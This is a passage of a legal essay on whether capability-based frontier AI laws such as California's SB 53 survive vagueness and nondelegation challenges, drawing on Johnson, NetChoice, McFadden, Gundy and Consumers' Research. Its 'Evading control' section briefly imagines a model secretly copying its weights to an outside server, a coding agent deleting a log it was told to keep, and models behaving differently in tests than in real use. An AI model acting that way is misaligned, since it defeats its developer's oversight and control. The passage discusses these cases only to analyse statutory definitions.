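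By then everyone would agree about the size of the effect, but they could still disagree about whether it was substantial. The model has raised the success rate by three quarters, yet 65 percent of novices still fail. Suppose a real weapon required five steps, each as hard as the one in the trial and independent of the others. A novice's chance of completing all five would rise from about 1 in 3,100 to about 1 in 190, a sixteenfold increase but only half a percentage point. The order didn't specify which of these measures counted, and more data wouldn't settle the question.

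The measured gain depends just as much on the comparison group. The 40 people without the model had the internet. If they had also had last year's chatbots, the gain might have disappeared, and if they had had only a library, it might have been much larger. The order also did not specify which tools the comparison group should have. This left developers in roughly the position of the contractors in *Connally*, who could measure wages but did not know which wage to match.

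Before training, a company could only extrapolate from its earlier models. Before release, it could run a trial like this one, but it still wouldn't know what score would meet the order's wording. Even an actual attack would be limited evidence, because the wording was about non-experts in general. One person's success with a model doesn't show how many others would have succeeded, or whether that person would have succeeded without it.

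Officials would have the most discretion after seeing the results. They could, without contradicting the text, emphasize the three-quarters increase to one company and the 65 percent failure rate to another. But some cases are clear. If 38 of 40 novices succeeded with the model and 2 of 40 without it, nobody would argue about "substantially", and under *Hoffman Estates* the model's developer would have little chance of getting the whole law struck down.

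No company ever had to rely on this phrase, because a compute threshold applied instead. A statute that imposed fines based on the same words, without assigning anyone to define them precisely, would be much more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge.

### Expert-level assistance

"Expert-level assistance," the phrase in California's SB 53 that New York has copied, can mean either advice as good as an expert would give or advice that lets the user work as well as an expert. In the invented trial, specialists who read the transcripts might rate the model's advice as highly as their own, even though 26 of the 40 novices who received it failed. Those novices might have done no better with a professor coaching them by text message. The first reading seems better, since "expert-level" describes the assistance and not the result.

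It is still unclear which kind of expert the term means. A graduate student, a professor of virology and a veteran of a state weapons program would all count in some contexts, but they would give very different advice. Courts would ask how the AI industry understands the term. Developers are familiar with the idea because they often compare their models with human specialists, but the industry has no agreed score at which a model counts as an expert.

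The rest of the definition narrows the problem considerably, because a developer can ignore expert-level help with anything that could not plausibly cause a disaster of the size SB 53 specifies.

A large developer also supplies much of the missing precision through the capability thresholds in its own framework. If the framework requires extra security for any model that matches the median score of 20 virologists on a named test, the company knows exactly when it has to act, whatever "expert-level" means in the statute. Only three duties still depend directly on the statutory definition: to report certain incidents, to summarize risk assessments for the state, and not to mislead anyone about catastrophic risk.

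Few of these questions need an answer before training, since SB 53 identifies covered developers by compute. Before release, a developer can have specialists grade the model's answers. After an attack, investigators may have the actual conversation, and specialists can compare it with the advice they would have given. A court is then judging something that happened, so it can more easily check whether the attorney general has acted fairly. But fair notice has to come before the conduct, so a transcript recovered after the attack doesn't help a company that had to make its decision earlier.

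### Evading control

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The 2023 order covered only evasion "through means of deception or obfuscation".

A model that secretly copies its own weights to an outside server, against its developer's instructions, has evaded control on any reading. A harder case would be a coding agent that deletes a log file it was told to leave alone, in order to free up disk space and finish its task. Engineers might reconstruct every step and still disagree about whether this was evasion or a mistake, because evasion usually implies intent and there is no agreed way to determine whether a model intended something.

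Read literally, the words "or user" also mean that a model evades a user's control when it refuses an order to write malware because its developer trained it to refuse. A sensible court would not count this refusal, but it would need more than the word "evade" to explain why.

The duty to report a deception depends on whether it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The size of the required disaster again does much to narrow that duty, since a deleted log file matters only as evidence of a far greater danger. Such evidence is hard to judge because a small deception may be an early sign of something serious or just a quirk.

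Before training, nobody can know whether a model will behave like this. Before release, developers can test for the behavior in simulated settings, but a model that passes may still act differently in real use. The vagueness doctrine doesn't address this kind of factual uncertainty. After an incident, the attorney general could use hindsight to call an odd event an obvious warning, but a cautious developer can protect itself fairly easily by reporting doubtful cases. It would have no similarly easy protection if the law prohibited releasing a model that might evade control.

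### Similar or greater performance

The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 measured new models against a reference model from 2024. Its phrase "similar or greater performance" is the easiest of the four to apply, and the only one that drafters wrote for use before training. After training, the developer could run the benchmarks and outsiders could repeat them. Coverage did not depend on harm, so an incident would not have changed whether the bill covered a model.

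The bill still left room for argument because it had no rule for averaging benchmark scores and no margin within which they counted as similar. Suppose the reference model scores 80, 60 and 45 percent on three popular benchmarks, and a new model scores 90, 50 and 36. Their averages, 62 and 59 percent, seem similar, but the new model trails by about ten points on two of the three tests. The bill also did not specify whether the reference was the best or the worst model above the compute threshold, so a badly trained model that used 10^26 operations could have set a very low standard.

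An enforcer could have chosen whichever benchmark suited the case, but published scores would have limited this freedom because anyone could have checked whether the state was treating two companies with the same results alike. The stakes were higher because the phrase was part of the trigger, so a company that misjudged it would have been wrong about whether any of the bill's duties applied.

### Imagined misuse and real models

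A challenger would probably start with *Johnson*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made judges imagine an ordinary burglary and compare its risk with an unspecified standard. Nobody can observe a capability directly, and the claim that a model can help a novice build a weapon is a prediction about what would happen if a novice tried. A judge would therefore have to imagine the novice's skill, patience, money and choice of questions, and then decide whether the model's help was good enough to count.

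The 2023 order required a further guess because it covered models that "could be easily modified" to become dangerous, and a team of specialists with a large computing budget can easily make changes that a hobbyist can't. The order also combined a judgment about capability with a judgment about how serious the risk was, and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that risk is even harder to measure than capability. On this view, capability wording has both of the defects that together made the clause in *Johnson* unconstitutionally vague.

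The best reply is that there is an actual model to test. A developer can give it to novices, and a court can hear evidence about the results. An engineer who certifies that a bridge can carry a 40-tonne truck is also predicting something that may never happen, but can examine the bridge. Judges applying the law in *Johnson* had nothing comparable to examine. The companies are also unusually expert and the penalties are civil, and under *Hoffman Estates* both facts lead courts to demand less clarity.

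I think the bridge comparison is limited, because the engineer knows that the load is 40 tonnes. If a law required only that bridges carry "heavy traffic", an engineer with a real bridge and a perfect test still could not tell whether the bridge complied.

Capability wording is therefore vague to the extent that legislators leave out the conditions of the test: who the user is, what the comparison is, which task counts and how much improvement is enough. Referring to hypothetical use does not in itself make the wording vague.

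The reply also fails before training, when there is no model to examine. A ban on training any model that would provide expert-level assistance would be much closer to the clause struck down in *Johnson* than a duty to assess a finished model would.

The recent ruling that should most worry California's lawyers is *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), which concerned the state's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, a children's privacy law. It came from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind federal trial courts in California. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, had sued before the law took effect. One provision prohibited businesses from using a child's personal information in a way they knew, or had reason to know, was "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. Others allowed certain uses of data only if the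 business could show a compelling reason that they were in "the best interests of children". Penalties were up to $2,500 per child for negligent violations and $7,500 for intentional ones.

The judges found these provisions likely too vague and kept a preliminary injunction (a temporary court order against enforcement) in place. California had offered clear examples of material detriment, such as using data to connect a child with an abuser. The court called these examples extreme and asked about lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings, on which the law gave no guidance. California also argued that family courts apply a "best interests" standard every day. The judges answered that a family court looks at one child and a detailed record, while a business would have to decide in advance what was best for every child who might use its service.

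A frontier developer faces a similar task, since it must predict what its model will do for every possible user. SB 53 also relies on the word "material". But the children's law failed largely because the harms it covered ranged from financial exploitation to hurt feelings, whereas SB 53 specifies the harm by the number of casualties or the amount of damage. The court also stressed that laws affecting speech must be especially clear. That requirement could make SB 53's publication duties harder for California to defend, though it matters less for a company's duty to follow its own security plan.

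A challenge to SB 53 as a whole would probably fail. A company would have a much better chance if it faced a fine because it and the attorney general disagreed about whether a borderline case counted as "expert-level" help.

### Drug analogues and missile parts

Courts have upheld criminal laws with wording at least as loose as SB 53's. Congress passed the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act in 1986 to stop chemists from escaping drug laws by slightly altering a banned molecule. Broadly, the Act covers a substance if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug on the two strictest federal lists and its effect on the nervous system is substantially similar or greater. This test closely resembles "similar or greater performance" in both wording and purpose, since the drafters of each expected technology to get around a fixed line.

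Stephen McFadden supplied such substances to a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia. According to *United States v. Stephen McFadden*, Midpage's summary of the case in the lower appeals court, a chemist and a pharmacologist from the Drug Enforcement Administration testified that the substances were substantially similar to listed drugs. A defense expert disputed their methods and conclusions. The jury believed the government's experts, and McFadden received a sentence of 33 months.

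In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), a brief supporting McFadden's appeal to the Supreme Court, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers argued that scientists had no consensus on substantial similarity and that the appeals courts used several markedly different tests. AI companies could make much the same complaint about capability tests.

The Supreme Court's *McFadden v. United States* (2015) was mainly about what a defendant must know. All nine justices voted to set aside the judgment against McFadden because the government must prove that a defendant knew he was dealing with a regulated substance. The Court did not strike down the Act, and it observed that this requirement reduces concerns about vagueness. Later that year, the Ninth Circuit (2015) relied on that observation when it upheld another conviction in an unpublished ruling. The ruling also cited a 2005 decision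 reporting that every appeals court to consider the question had upheld the Act's definition.

Expert disagreement about whether a substance meets a legal standard thus does not make the standard void, even when the penalty is prison. But the Act is easier to defend than a capability threshold for two reasons. First, it compares substances with drugs on a published list, while SB 1047 compared new models with one that may not have existed, and SB 53 has no list of experts. Second, the Act requires knowledge, whereas SB 53's civil penalty has no general knowledge requirement.

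Adding a knowledge requirement would help less than *McFadden* suggests. In *NetChoice*, California pointed to the words "reason to know", but the Ninth Circuit said they could not cure the vagueness when what a business had to know was itself unclear. A drug dealer can know a molecule's structure and effects, but a developer who knows that 14 of 40 novices succeeded still can't know whether that is "substantial" until someone decides what the word means.

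Export control law offers a comparison because some of its rules depend on what an item was designed for. In *United States v. Lachman* (2004), the defendants had exported to India a control panel for a hot isostatic press, a machine that treats materials with heat and high pressure and can help make missile parts. They needed a license if the panel was "specially designed" for a controlled press. They argued that the phrase covered only equipment with no other use, and the panel could also run uncontrolled presses. The trial judge found the phrase too vague and threw out the jury's guilty verdicts. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston, restored them, reasoning that a regulation is not void just because it needs interpretation, particularly when it applies to sophisticated companies that can consult lawyers.

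*Lachman* is good authority for expecting technology companies to work out what technical rules mean, but weaker support for capability thresholds. A manufacturer usually knows what it designed a control panel to do, but nobody designs a general-purpose model to help with pathogens. That ability may emerge from training on ordinary biology, and the developer may learn of it only by testing.

### Vagueness claims against AI laws

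No court has yet ruled on a vagueness challenge to a frontier AI law, and no developer appears to have sued over one. The closest evidence comes from three federal suits in which xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, has challenged other state AI laws.

Only one of these suits has produced a ruling on vagueness. It challenges California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and lists twelve topics the summary must include. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) considers the suit worth following, even though the law is modest, because the complaint previews constitutional arguments against AI regulation. California replied that the law gives "sufficient guidance", according to *California opposes xAI's injunction against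 AI data disclosure law* (MLex, 2026).

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training disclosure law in March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the ruling at length. xAI had objected that the law did not define "dataset" or "data point". Bernal noted that xAI used "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint and had not alleged that the term was ambiguous by industry standards. xAI also objected that the list of topics was not exhaustive, but Bernal pointed out that the Ninth Circuit had accepted laws with no list of factors.

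Other questions had to wait for more evidence, including whether "training" data differs from "development" data. xAI also asked whether the law covered systems that a developer licenses from someone else, but Bernal declined to answer because xAI had not alleged that it had any. He treated the challenge as limited to xAI's own situation, although xAI's motion had described the due process claim as an attack on the law "on [its] face". The ruling was preliminary, and Bernal left open whether later evidence would change the result. xAI appealed, and the case was before the Ninth Circuit in spring 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

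Under Bernal's reasoning, a frontier developer that uses "expert-level" in its own safety framework, and reports test results in those terms, would have trouble persuading a judge that it can't understand the phrase. The analogy isn't perfect, because a dataset is something a company already has, while expert-level help is a matter of degree.

xAI sued over Colorado's AI act on April 9, 2026. The act was meant to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in areas such as mortgage lending and hiring. Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* reports xAI's claim that the act fails to define this term adequately, along with "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "historical discrimination". xAI added that the vagueness "invites arbitrary enforcement", since only the state attorney general can enforce the act. The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, its first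 intervention against a state AI law according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Its own complaint was about equal protection, not vagueness.

Within days, a magistrate judge paused enforcement at the parties' joint request. HR Dive (2026) reports that xAI would file an amended complaint or request an injunction within 28 days of Colorado adopting implementing rules or new legislation. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) counted the case as the first legal victory for the Justice Department's AI task force, but the judge did not rule on vagueness or any other constitutional question.

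The Minnesota suit bears only indirectly on fair notice. The state's 2026 "nudification" law prohibits companies from letting users create realistic images that add an intimate body part to a photo of an identifiable person, with penalties of up to $500,000. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only free speech claims. According to ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026), xAI complained that the definition of "intimate part" is too broad and includes body parts that people routinely show in public. A definition can be too broad and still be clear, so this complaint is not about fair notice.

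Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the Minnesota law on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited too long to sue, and did not discuss whether its claims were likely to succeed. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during xAI's appeal, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it offers no guidance on how courts will read capability wording.

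The lack of suits against frontier AI laws is not very surprising, since California's is the only one in force and it lets developers write their own thresholds. A company with a strong case would also have to say publicly in court that it could not tell whether its model gives expert-level help with weapons.

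## How much Congress may leave to an agency

Congress could fix vague capability wording by telling an agency to define it, much as Executive Order 14110 told the Secretary of Commerce to turn "high levels of performance" into technical conditions. Developers would then have a clear rule to follow. But if the statute left almost everything to the agency, they could object that the agency had made the law.

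Their objection would rest on the nondelegation doctrine. Courts draw it from the opening of Article I, which gives Congress "all legislative Powers herein granted". Congress can still leave officials a good deal of discretion in carrying out a law, so courts need a way to tell that discretion from lawmaking.

### The intelligible principle test

Since *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court has allowed Congress to delegate power to an official if the law lays down an "intelligible principle" that the official has to follow. Chief Justice William Howard Taft stated this test for a unanimous Court. The case concerned a tariff law that set import duties, such as four cents a pound on barium dioxide, and let the president change them by up to 50 percent to offset differences between American and foreign production costs.

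Justice Elena Kagan restated the nondelegation test in the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025). Congress must make clear what general policy an agency should pursue and the limits of its authority. Courts generally also check whether they and the public could tell if the agency had followed the law. The more power Congress gives an agency, the more guidance it must provide. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that Congress need not give any direction on how an agency defines a minor technical term, but must give "substantial guidance" for rules that could affect the whole economy.

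### The two laws that failed

The Supreme Court has struck down only two federal statutes for giving the executive branch too much lawmaking power, both in 1935. *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* was about "hot oil", petroleum that companies had produced or taken out of storage beyond state quotas. Congress let the president ban its shipment between states but gave no criterion for when to do so.

*A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* involved a far larger power. The president could approve "codes of fair competition" for trades throughout the country, guided by little more than the general aim of reviving the economy. Justice Benjamin Cardozo called this "delegation running riot". According to Justice Gorsuch (2019) in *Gundy v. United States*, a group of New York poultry butchers wrote the code in the case, which often made it a crime to let customers pick their own chickens.

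Congress drafted its next New Deal laws more carefully, but that hardly explains a nine-decade record. The Court has also found guidance in a statute's purpose and surrounding provisions. It has upheld powers to regulate in the "public interest" and to set "just and reasonable" rates because the rest of each statute gave those phrases some content. Gorsuch adds that courts now enforce part of the limit on delegation through other doctrines. He notes that successful vagueness challenges address much the same problem, and that the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization for agency powers of great significance, serves the same constitutional rule.

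No later case appears to have added a third. The *Harvard Law Review* comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) opens by describing "another bad year for nondelegation". In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against President Trump's tariffs only because the emergency powers statute behind them did not authorize tariffs, so the Court did not have to decide how much tariff power Congress may give away. *Vesting Clause Asymmetry in Justice Thomas's Learning Resources Dissent*, published in Notice & Comment, highlights a dissent in which Justice Clarence Thomas, writing alone, found no separation-of-powers problem in the statute.

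### Air pollution and emergency drug bans

Two rulings that upheld delegations involved standards most like a capability threshold. *Whitman v American Trucking Associations* (2001) concerned the Clean Air Act's instruction that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this delegation without dissent. It read "requisite" to mean neither stricter nor weaker than necessary, and held that a statute needs no "determinate criterion" for how much of a harm is too much.

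A law against models that give novices too much help with weapons would leave an agency to decide how much help is too much. *Whitman* suggests that this alone would not make the law invalid, but the Clean Air Act at least specified which harm the EPA had to prevent. A statute about "dangerous" models might leave the agency to decide both which harm to prevent and how much of it is too much.

*Whitman* also held that an agency cannot cure an invalid delegation by voluntarily adopting a narrow reading of its own power. Vagueness is different because regulations can clarify a vague law, as the village could have done with its drug paraphernalia ordinance in *Hoffman Estates*. If Commerce published an exact test for dangerous models, the test would help the government answer a vagueness claim but not a delegation claim, which depends on what Congress wrote.

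Thomas agreed with the result in *Whitman* but, according to Casebriefs, thought some decisions might be too significant to delegate even under an intelligible principle. Deciding which AI models anyone may release could be one of them.

*Touby v. United States* (1991) is the better precedent for a capability threshold, because it concerned an official who put particular products on a list. The Attorney General could temporarily ban a drug if this was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Attorney General first had to consider the history and current pattern of the drug's abuse, the scope, duration and significance of that abuse, and any risk to public health. The Court upheld the law and stressed these constraints.

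Congress could produce a workable first draft of a power to designate AI models by replacing "drug" with "model" and "abuse" with "misuse" in the drug-scheduling statute. The fit is imperfect because a drug can have a record of abuse before it is listed, while regulators would want to designate a dangerous model before anyone had misused it. They would therefore have to rely on tests.

### Gorsuch's stricter test

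*Gundy* was about a 2006 law that required sex offenders to register. Congress gave the Attorney General "the authority to specify the applicability" of the law's requirements to the roughly 500,000 people convicted before it passed. Herman Gundy, one of them, faced a further ten-year prison term for failing to register.

He lost five to three, with Justice Brett Kavanaugh not participating. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's (2019) summary of their opinion, Kagan and three other justices concluded from the law's context and purpose that it required the Attorney General to register the earlier offenders, which left only questions of feasibility. Justice Samuel Alito cast the fifth vote but said he would support reconsidering the doctrine if a majority wanted to, Reason reported.

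Gorsuch dissented, joined by Roberts and Thomas. His argument has five steps:

1. The people gave all federal legislative power to Congress, and Congress cannot change that arrangement by giving the power away.
2. Legislative power means the power to adopt general rules that govern the future conduct of private persons.
3. The framers made lawmaking difficult on purpose. A bill needs both houses and usually the president's signature, which encourages deliberation, protects minorities and lets voters know whom to blame. An official who can write rules alone avoids all of this.
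4. Judges have to enforce the limit, because legislators often benefit from passing a hard problem to someone else.
5. Congress may therefore let the executive fill in details, find the facts on which a rule depends, or exercise powers that already belong to the executive. It may not let the executive choose the policy.

In his examples, Congress could let a tax official design the stamps for margarine packages because the design was a detail. It could make the legality of the Brooklyn Bridge depend on whether the Secretary of War found that it would obstruct ships, because that was a question of fact. Congress also has more freedom to delegate in foreign affairs, where the president has constitutional powers of his own.

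Gorsuch argued that Taft had used "intelligible principle" merely to summarize these older rules, and that later judges turned the phrase into a much weaker test. He thought a court applying the principle properly should ask whether the statute limits the executive to finding facts, whether it lists the facts to consider and the criteria for judging them, and, most importantly, whether Congress made the policy judgments. In his view, the registration law met none of these conditions. He suggested that Congress could have required all the earlier offenders to register and let the Attorney General exempt those who posed no "imminent hazard", the phrase from *Touby*.

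The earliest Congresses delegated broadly, as Kavanaugh pointed out in 2025, which is a difficulty for this argument. A 1790 law let officials grant patents for inventions they considered "sufficiently useful and important", and a 1794 law let the president impose embargoes whenever, in his opinion, public safety required it. Gorsuch replied that patents and embargoes did not involve traditionally legislative functions, or fell within powers the executive historically had. This answers the examples but makes the test depend on sorting government powers into historical categories, none of which was drawn up with AI models in mind.

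The line between policy and detail can also be hard to draw, as Gorsuch conceded. Justice Antonin Scalia went further in an earlier case, arguing that once everyone accepts that officials must make some policy judgments, the dispute is over how much policy they may make. The strict test would still change results because it requires Congress to decide much more, but judges would have much to disagree about in applying it.

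### The demand for a number

In *Consumers' Research*, the challengers asked the justices to tighten the nondelegation doctrine by holding certain statutes invalid unless Congress puts a number in them. Such a rule would bear directly on AI thresholds.

Since 1996, telephone companies and other carriers have had to pay into a fund that subsidizes service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The statute requires the payments to be "sufficient" but sets no amount. Every quarter, the FCC calculates the percentage of revenue each carrier must pay by dividing the fund's expected costs by the carriers' total expected revenue. For the first quarter of 2022 the figure was 25.2 percent, so a carrier expecting $100 million in revenue owed $25.2 million.

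The nonprofit Consumers' Research, a carrier and several consumers challenged that figure. They argued that the payments were taxes and that Congress must set a rate or cap when it lets an agency collect taxes. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them on a different ground. It held that the combination of Congress's delegation to the FCC and the FCC's reliance on a private company was unconstitutional, even if neither was unconstitutional by itself.

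The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Kagan wrote that the Court had twice refused to create a special rule for taxes, and that many other laws, including those that fund the Federal Reserve Board and federal deposit insurance, let agencies raise money without a numeric limit. She also thought the proposed rule would produce absurd results, because a law that let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would pass, even though that limit would not constrain the agency, while a law with strict criteria but no number would fail.

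Without that rule, the case depended on whether the words of the statute gave enough guidance. Kagan read "sufficient" as both a minimum and a maximum. A friend asked to order sufficient food for five people would not be following instructions by ordering 500 boxes of pizza. She also read the statute as limiting the money to services that were affordable, already used by a substantial majority of residential customers, and essential to education, health or safety.

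The statute defines universal service as "an evolving level" of service that the FCC must redefine periodically as technology advances. The challengers said this let the agency redefine its own power. Kagan replied that technological change made such an instruction almost inevitable, and that the criteria stayed the same while the services changed. Congress could likewise let an agency update its tests for dangerous models every year, as long as the statute fixed what the tests must measure.

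Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Alito, argued that the law failed even the existing test. He did not ask the Court to adopt his *Gundy* test, because the challengers had not. As far as he could tell, the Court had never let an agency set a domestic tax without a rate from Congress, except for a few property taxes with a fixed total. The FCC's rate had risen from under 4% in 1998 to almost 37%, although he acknowledged that this was partly because carriers' taxable revenue had shrunk. Annual spending had nearly doubled after inflation. Kagan answered that some programs had barely started in 1998, and that from 1999 the inflation-adjusted total had grown only from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion.

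Gorsuch's best argument was about the word "consider". The statute required the FCC to "consider" whether a service was essential and widely used, and the agency had long understood this to mean that a service need not meet every criterion. Kagan treated the criteria as mandatory, which made the delegation much narrower. Gorsuch accused the majority of rewriting the law to save it, and the FCC's past practice lends his complaint some support. He also defended even an absurdly high cap, arguing that members of Congress would never vote for a $5 trillion limit because they would have to explain it to their constituents.

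Under the majority's reasoning, federal delegation law does not require AI legislation to include a compute threshold, and adding one would not necessarily help. If Congress let an agency regulate any model trained with more than 10^15 operations, for any reason the agency chose, the threshold would limit the agency about as little as the $5 trillion cap.

The majority declined to decide whether separate provisions on "advanced" and "additional" services for schools, libraries and health care providers were valid, because the challengers had made no specific argument about them. Gorsuch took this as a sign that the majority's tolerance has limits. The Cato Institute likewise argues that no precedent prevents the Court from striking down a statute in a future case.

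Still, a majority for a stricter test has become less likely. In 2019 Kavanaugh wrote, in a statement accompanying a Supreme Court order, that Gorsuch's analysis in *Gundy* might warrant further consideration. His statement suggested a possible majority of five, with Alito and the three *Gundy* dissenters. But in 2025 Roberts and Kavanaugh joined Kagan's opinion. Kavanaugh also wrote separately to defend the existing test, saying that the end of *Chevron* deference and the rise of the major questions doctrine had eased many concerns about broad delegations. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, summarized the decision as a refusal to revisit the test even for taxes.

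### A law against "dangerously capable" models

Suppose Congress passed a statute with one operative sentence: "The Secretary of Commerce shall designate AI models that are dangerously capable, and no person may release a designated model without a license." Like the police chief's public list in the earlier example, this would give fair notice without limiting which models the Secretary could designate.

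Under the current test, the sentence would probably survive if other parts of the statute showed which dangers Congress meant. A court would look at the statute's title, findings and remaining provisions, as Kagan did in *Gundy*. If these were all about weapons and cyberattacks, the court would likely save the law by limiting "dangerously" to those subjects. The Secretary could then designate a model because it helps people make nerve agents, but not because it seems likely to put accountants out of work.

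The case would be much closer if the statute contained nothing else. "Dangerously capable" is more of a criterion than the president had in *Panama Refining*, but the phrase has no legal history, unlike "just and reasonable" for utility rates. The power would also cover an entire industry, and the Court expects Congress to give more guidance when it grants power that broad. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* considers the current nondelegation doctrine of little relevance to such definitions. That seems right for most plausible bills, though perhaps not for one this bare.

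The one-sentence version would almost certainly fail Gorsuch's test. The Secretary would have to choose which dangers count, how likely they must be and how much benefit the public should give up to avoid them. Those are policy judgments rather than factual questions that laboratory testing could settle.

Now suppose Congress wrote a more detailed statute. The Secretary may designate a model only after finding, from tests, that it at least doubles the rate at which people without scientific training complete specified steps in making a weapon capable of killing more than 50 people. The doubling is measured against a group that has the internet and any AI model already released to the public. The Secretary must consider how well the developer's safeguards hold up, how reliable the tests are and whether other software offers the same help, and must publish reasons. Each designation expires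 after a year unless the Secretary renews it.

This version would easily pass the current test because it has a policy, a boundary and a standard that a judge could use to check the Secretary's work. In the earlier example of a trial with 80 novices, the success rate rose from 20 to 35 percent, which is less than double. The Secretary could not designate that model on those results, however worrying they seemed.

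It would also have a good chance under Gorsuch's test. Congress has chosen the danger, the comparison and the amount, and the Secretary mostly finds facts. Choosing which steps to test looks like a detail, though a hostile judge could point out that easy steps and hard steps would produce different lists. If Congress replaced "at least doubles" with "materially increases", the law would still pass the current test, because *Whitman* does not require a determinate criterion. The result would be less certain under Gorsuch's test. He thought *Touby* might have pointed the Court back toward the right questions, but he did not endorse its view that the drug law left the Attorney General mainly with fact-finding.

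A statute could require the Secretary to "find" something or merely to "consider" it, and the choice would matter more than it seems to. In *Consumers' Research*, Kagan read "consider" as a requirement, but Gorsuch cited a long line of cases in which an agency only had to think about a factor and could then give it little weight. A drafter can avoid the dispute by writing "find".

The other question is whether to let the Secretary add new kinds of danger. The majority accepted the FCC's power to adopt additional principles because those principles had to be consistent with the rest of the statute. A power to add dangers "comparable in severity" to the listed ones might survive on the same reasoning, but under Gorsuch's approach it would look like permission to write new law.

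A law's subject and the agency that administers it could also affect the result. Kavanaugh wrote that the doctrine has an even smaller role in national security and foreign policy, and Gorsuch's test allows more delegation where the president has independent powers. A law about exporting model weights would therefore be safer from a nondelegation challenge than one about licensing domestic releases, even if both used the same definition. Kavanaugh also suggested that courts might apply a stricter version of the doctrine to independent agencies, whose heads the president cannot remove at will. On that view, a new independent AI commission would be riskier than the Department of Commerce.

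### Letting private evaluators decide

Few officials know how to test a frontier model, so Congress might want private evaluators to do it. A separate rule, the private nondelegation doctrine, limits the governmental power that private parties may exercise. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let certain coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of their industry. It objected that the producers' interests were often adverse to those of the companies they would regulate. Congress then let boards of coal companies propose minimum prices that a government agency could approve, reject or change, and the Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940).

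The private company in *Consumers' Research* did not cross this line, even though an association of carriers owned it. It estimated the subsidy fund's costs and added up the carriers' revenue forecasts, but it could not make policy, and it had to ask the FCC when a rule was unclear. The FCC appointed its board, approved its budget and could revise its figures before using them. The challengers said the agency rubber-stamped the company's work. Kagan answered that the test was whether the figures could take effect without the agency's approval, however freely the agency gave it. She also rejected the Fifth Circuit's combination theory, reasoning that combining two valid arrangements of this kind does not make them invalid.

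An evaluator could therefore run the tests, write the report and recommend designation, as long as the Secretary made the decision. The Secretary could accept every recommendation without creating a private delegation problem. A statute that made a model illegal to release as soon as an accredited evaluator rated it dangerous would be much more vulnerable to challenge, particularly if rival developers funded or controlled the evaluator. Control by rivals would closely resemble *Carter Coal*, because one group of companies would decide what their competitors may sell.

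In cases between these, much depends on who sets the passing score. If the Secretary fixes the tasks and the score, an evaluator who reports that 31 of 40 novices succeeded is doing something like the fund company's arithmetic. If the regulations say only that evaluators should identify dangerous models, the evaluators have to decide what "dangerous" means. The Secretary would then need to review that judgment, and developers should be able to appeal to the department, as people who disagree with the fund company can appeal to the FCC. A rule that made an evaluator's verdict final unless the Secretary objected within 14 days would carry some risk, because the FCC, which had a similar 14-day period, had reviewed the figures before the period began.

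Congress has sometimes given private standards a larger role. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) notes that federal law defines "drug" partly by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a privately published reference work, and that Congress effectively adopted an industry body's toy safety standards, including future revisions. Agencies have less freedom, since a regulation must specify which version of a standard it adopts and cannot update automatically. An AI statute could likewise adopt a private body's capability tests, including future revisions. The automatic updates would be most open to challenge, because they would let the private body change who is covered without a government decision.

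Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately in *Consumers' Research* to express doubt that the private nondelegation doctrine has any basis in the Constitution, but no other justice joined her. Even without that doctrine, developers might have a due process objection. Gorsuch noted that some outside briefs had raised one against the fund company, because most of its directors represented groups with a financial stake in larger subsidies. The Court did not consider that argument, so a developer could still raise it against an evaluator that a competitor pays.

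## What courts decide for themselves after Loper Bright

Even when Congress has validly given an agency power over AI models, a developer can argue that the agency has used it on a model the statute doesn't cover. Federal courts now have to decide for themselves what the statute means. From 1984 to 2024, the rule known as *Chevron* deference often required them to accept the agency's interpretation.

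### Chevron's two steps

*Chevron U.S.A. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) was a dispute over the meaning of "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. Companies needed a permit to build or modify a stationary source of air pollution, and the Environmental Protection Agency let states treat a whole plant as one source. Suppose a refinery installs a boiler that emits ten tons of a pollutant a year and cuts an older boiler's emissions by twelve tons. The refinery needs a permit if each boiler counts as a source, but not if the whole plant does, because the plant's total emissions have fallen.

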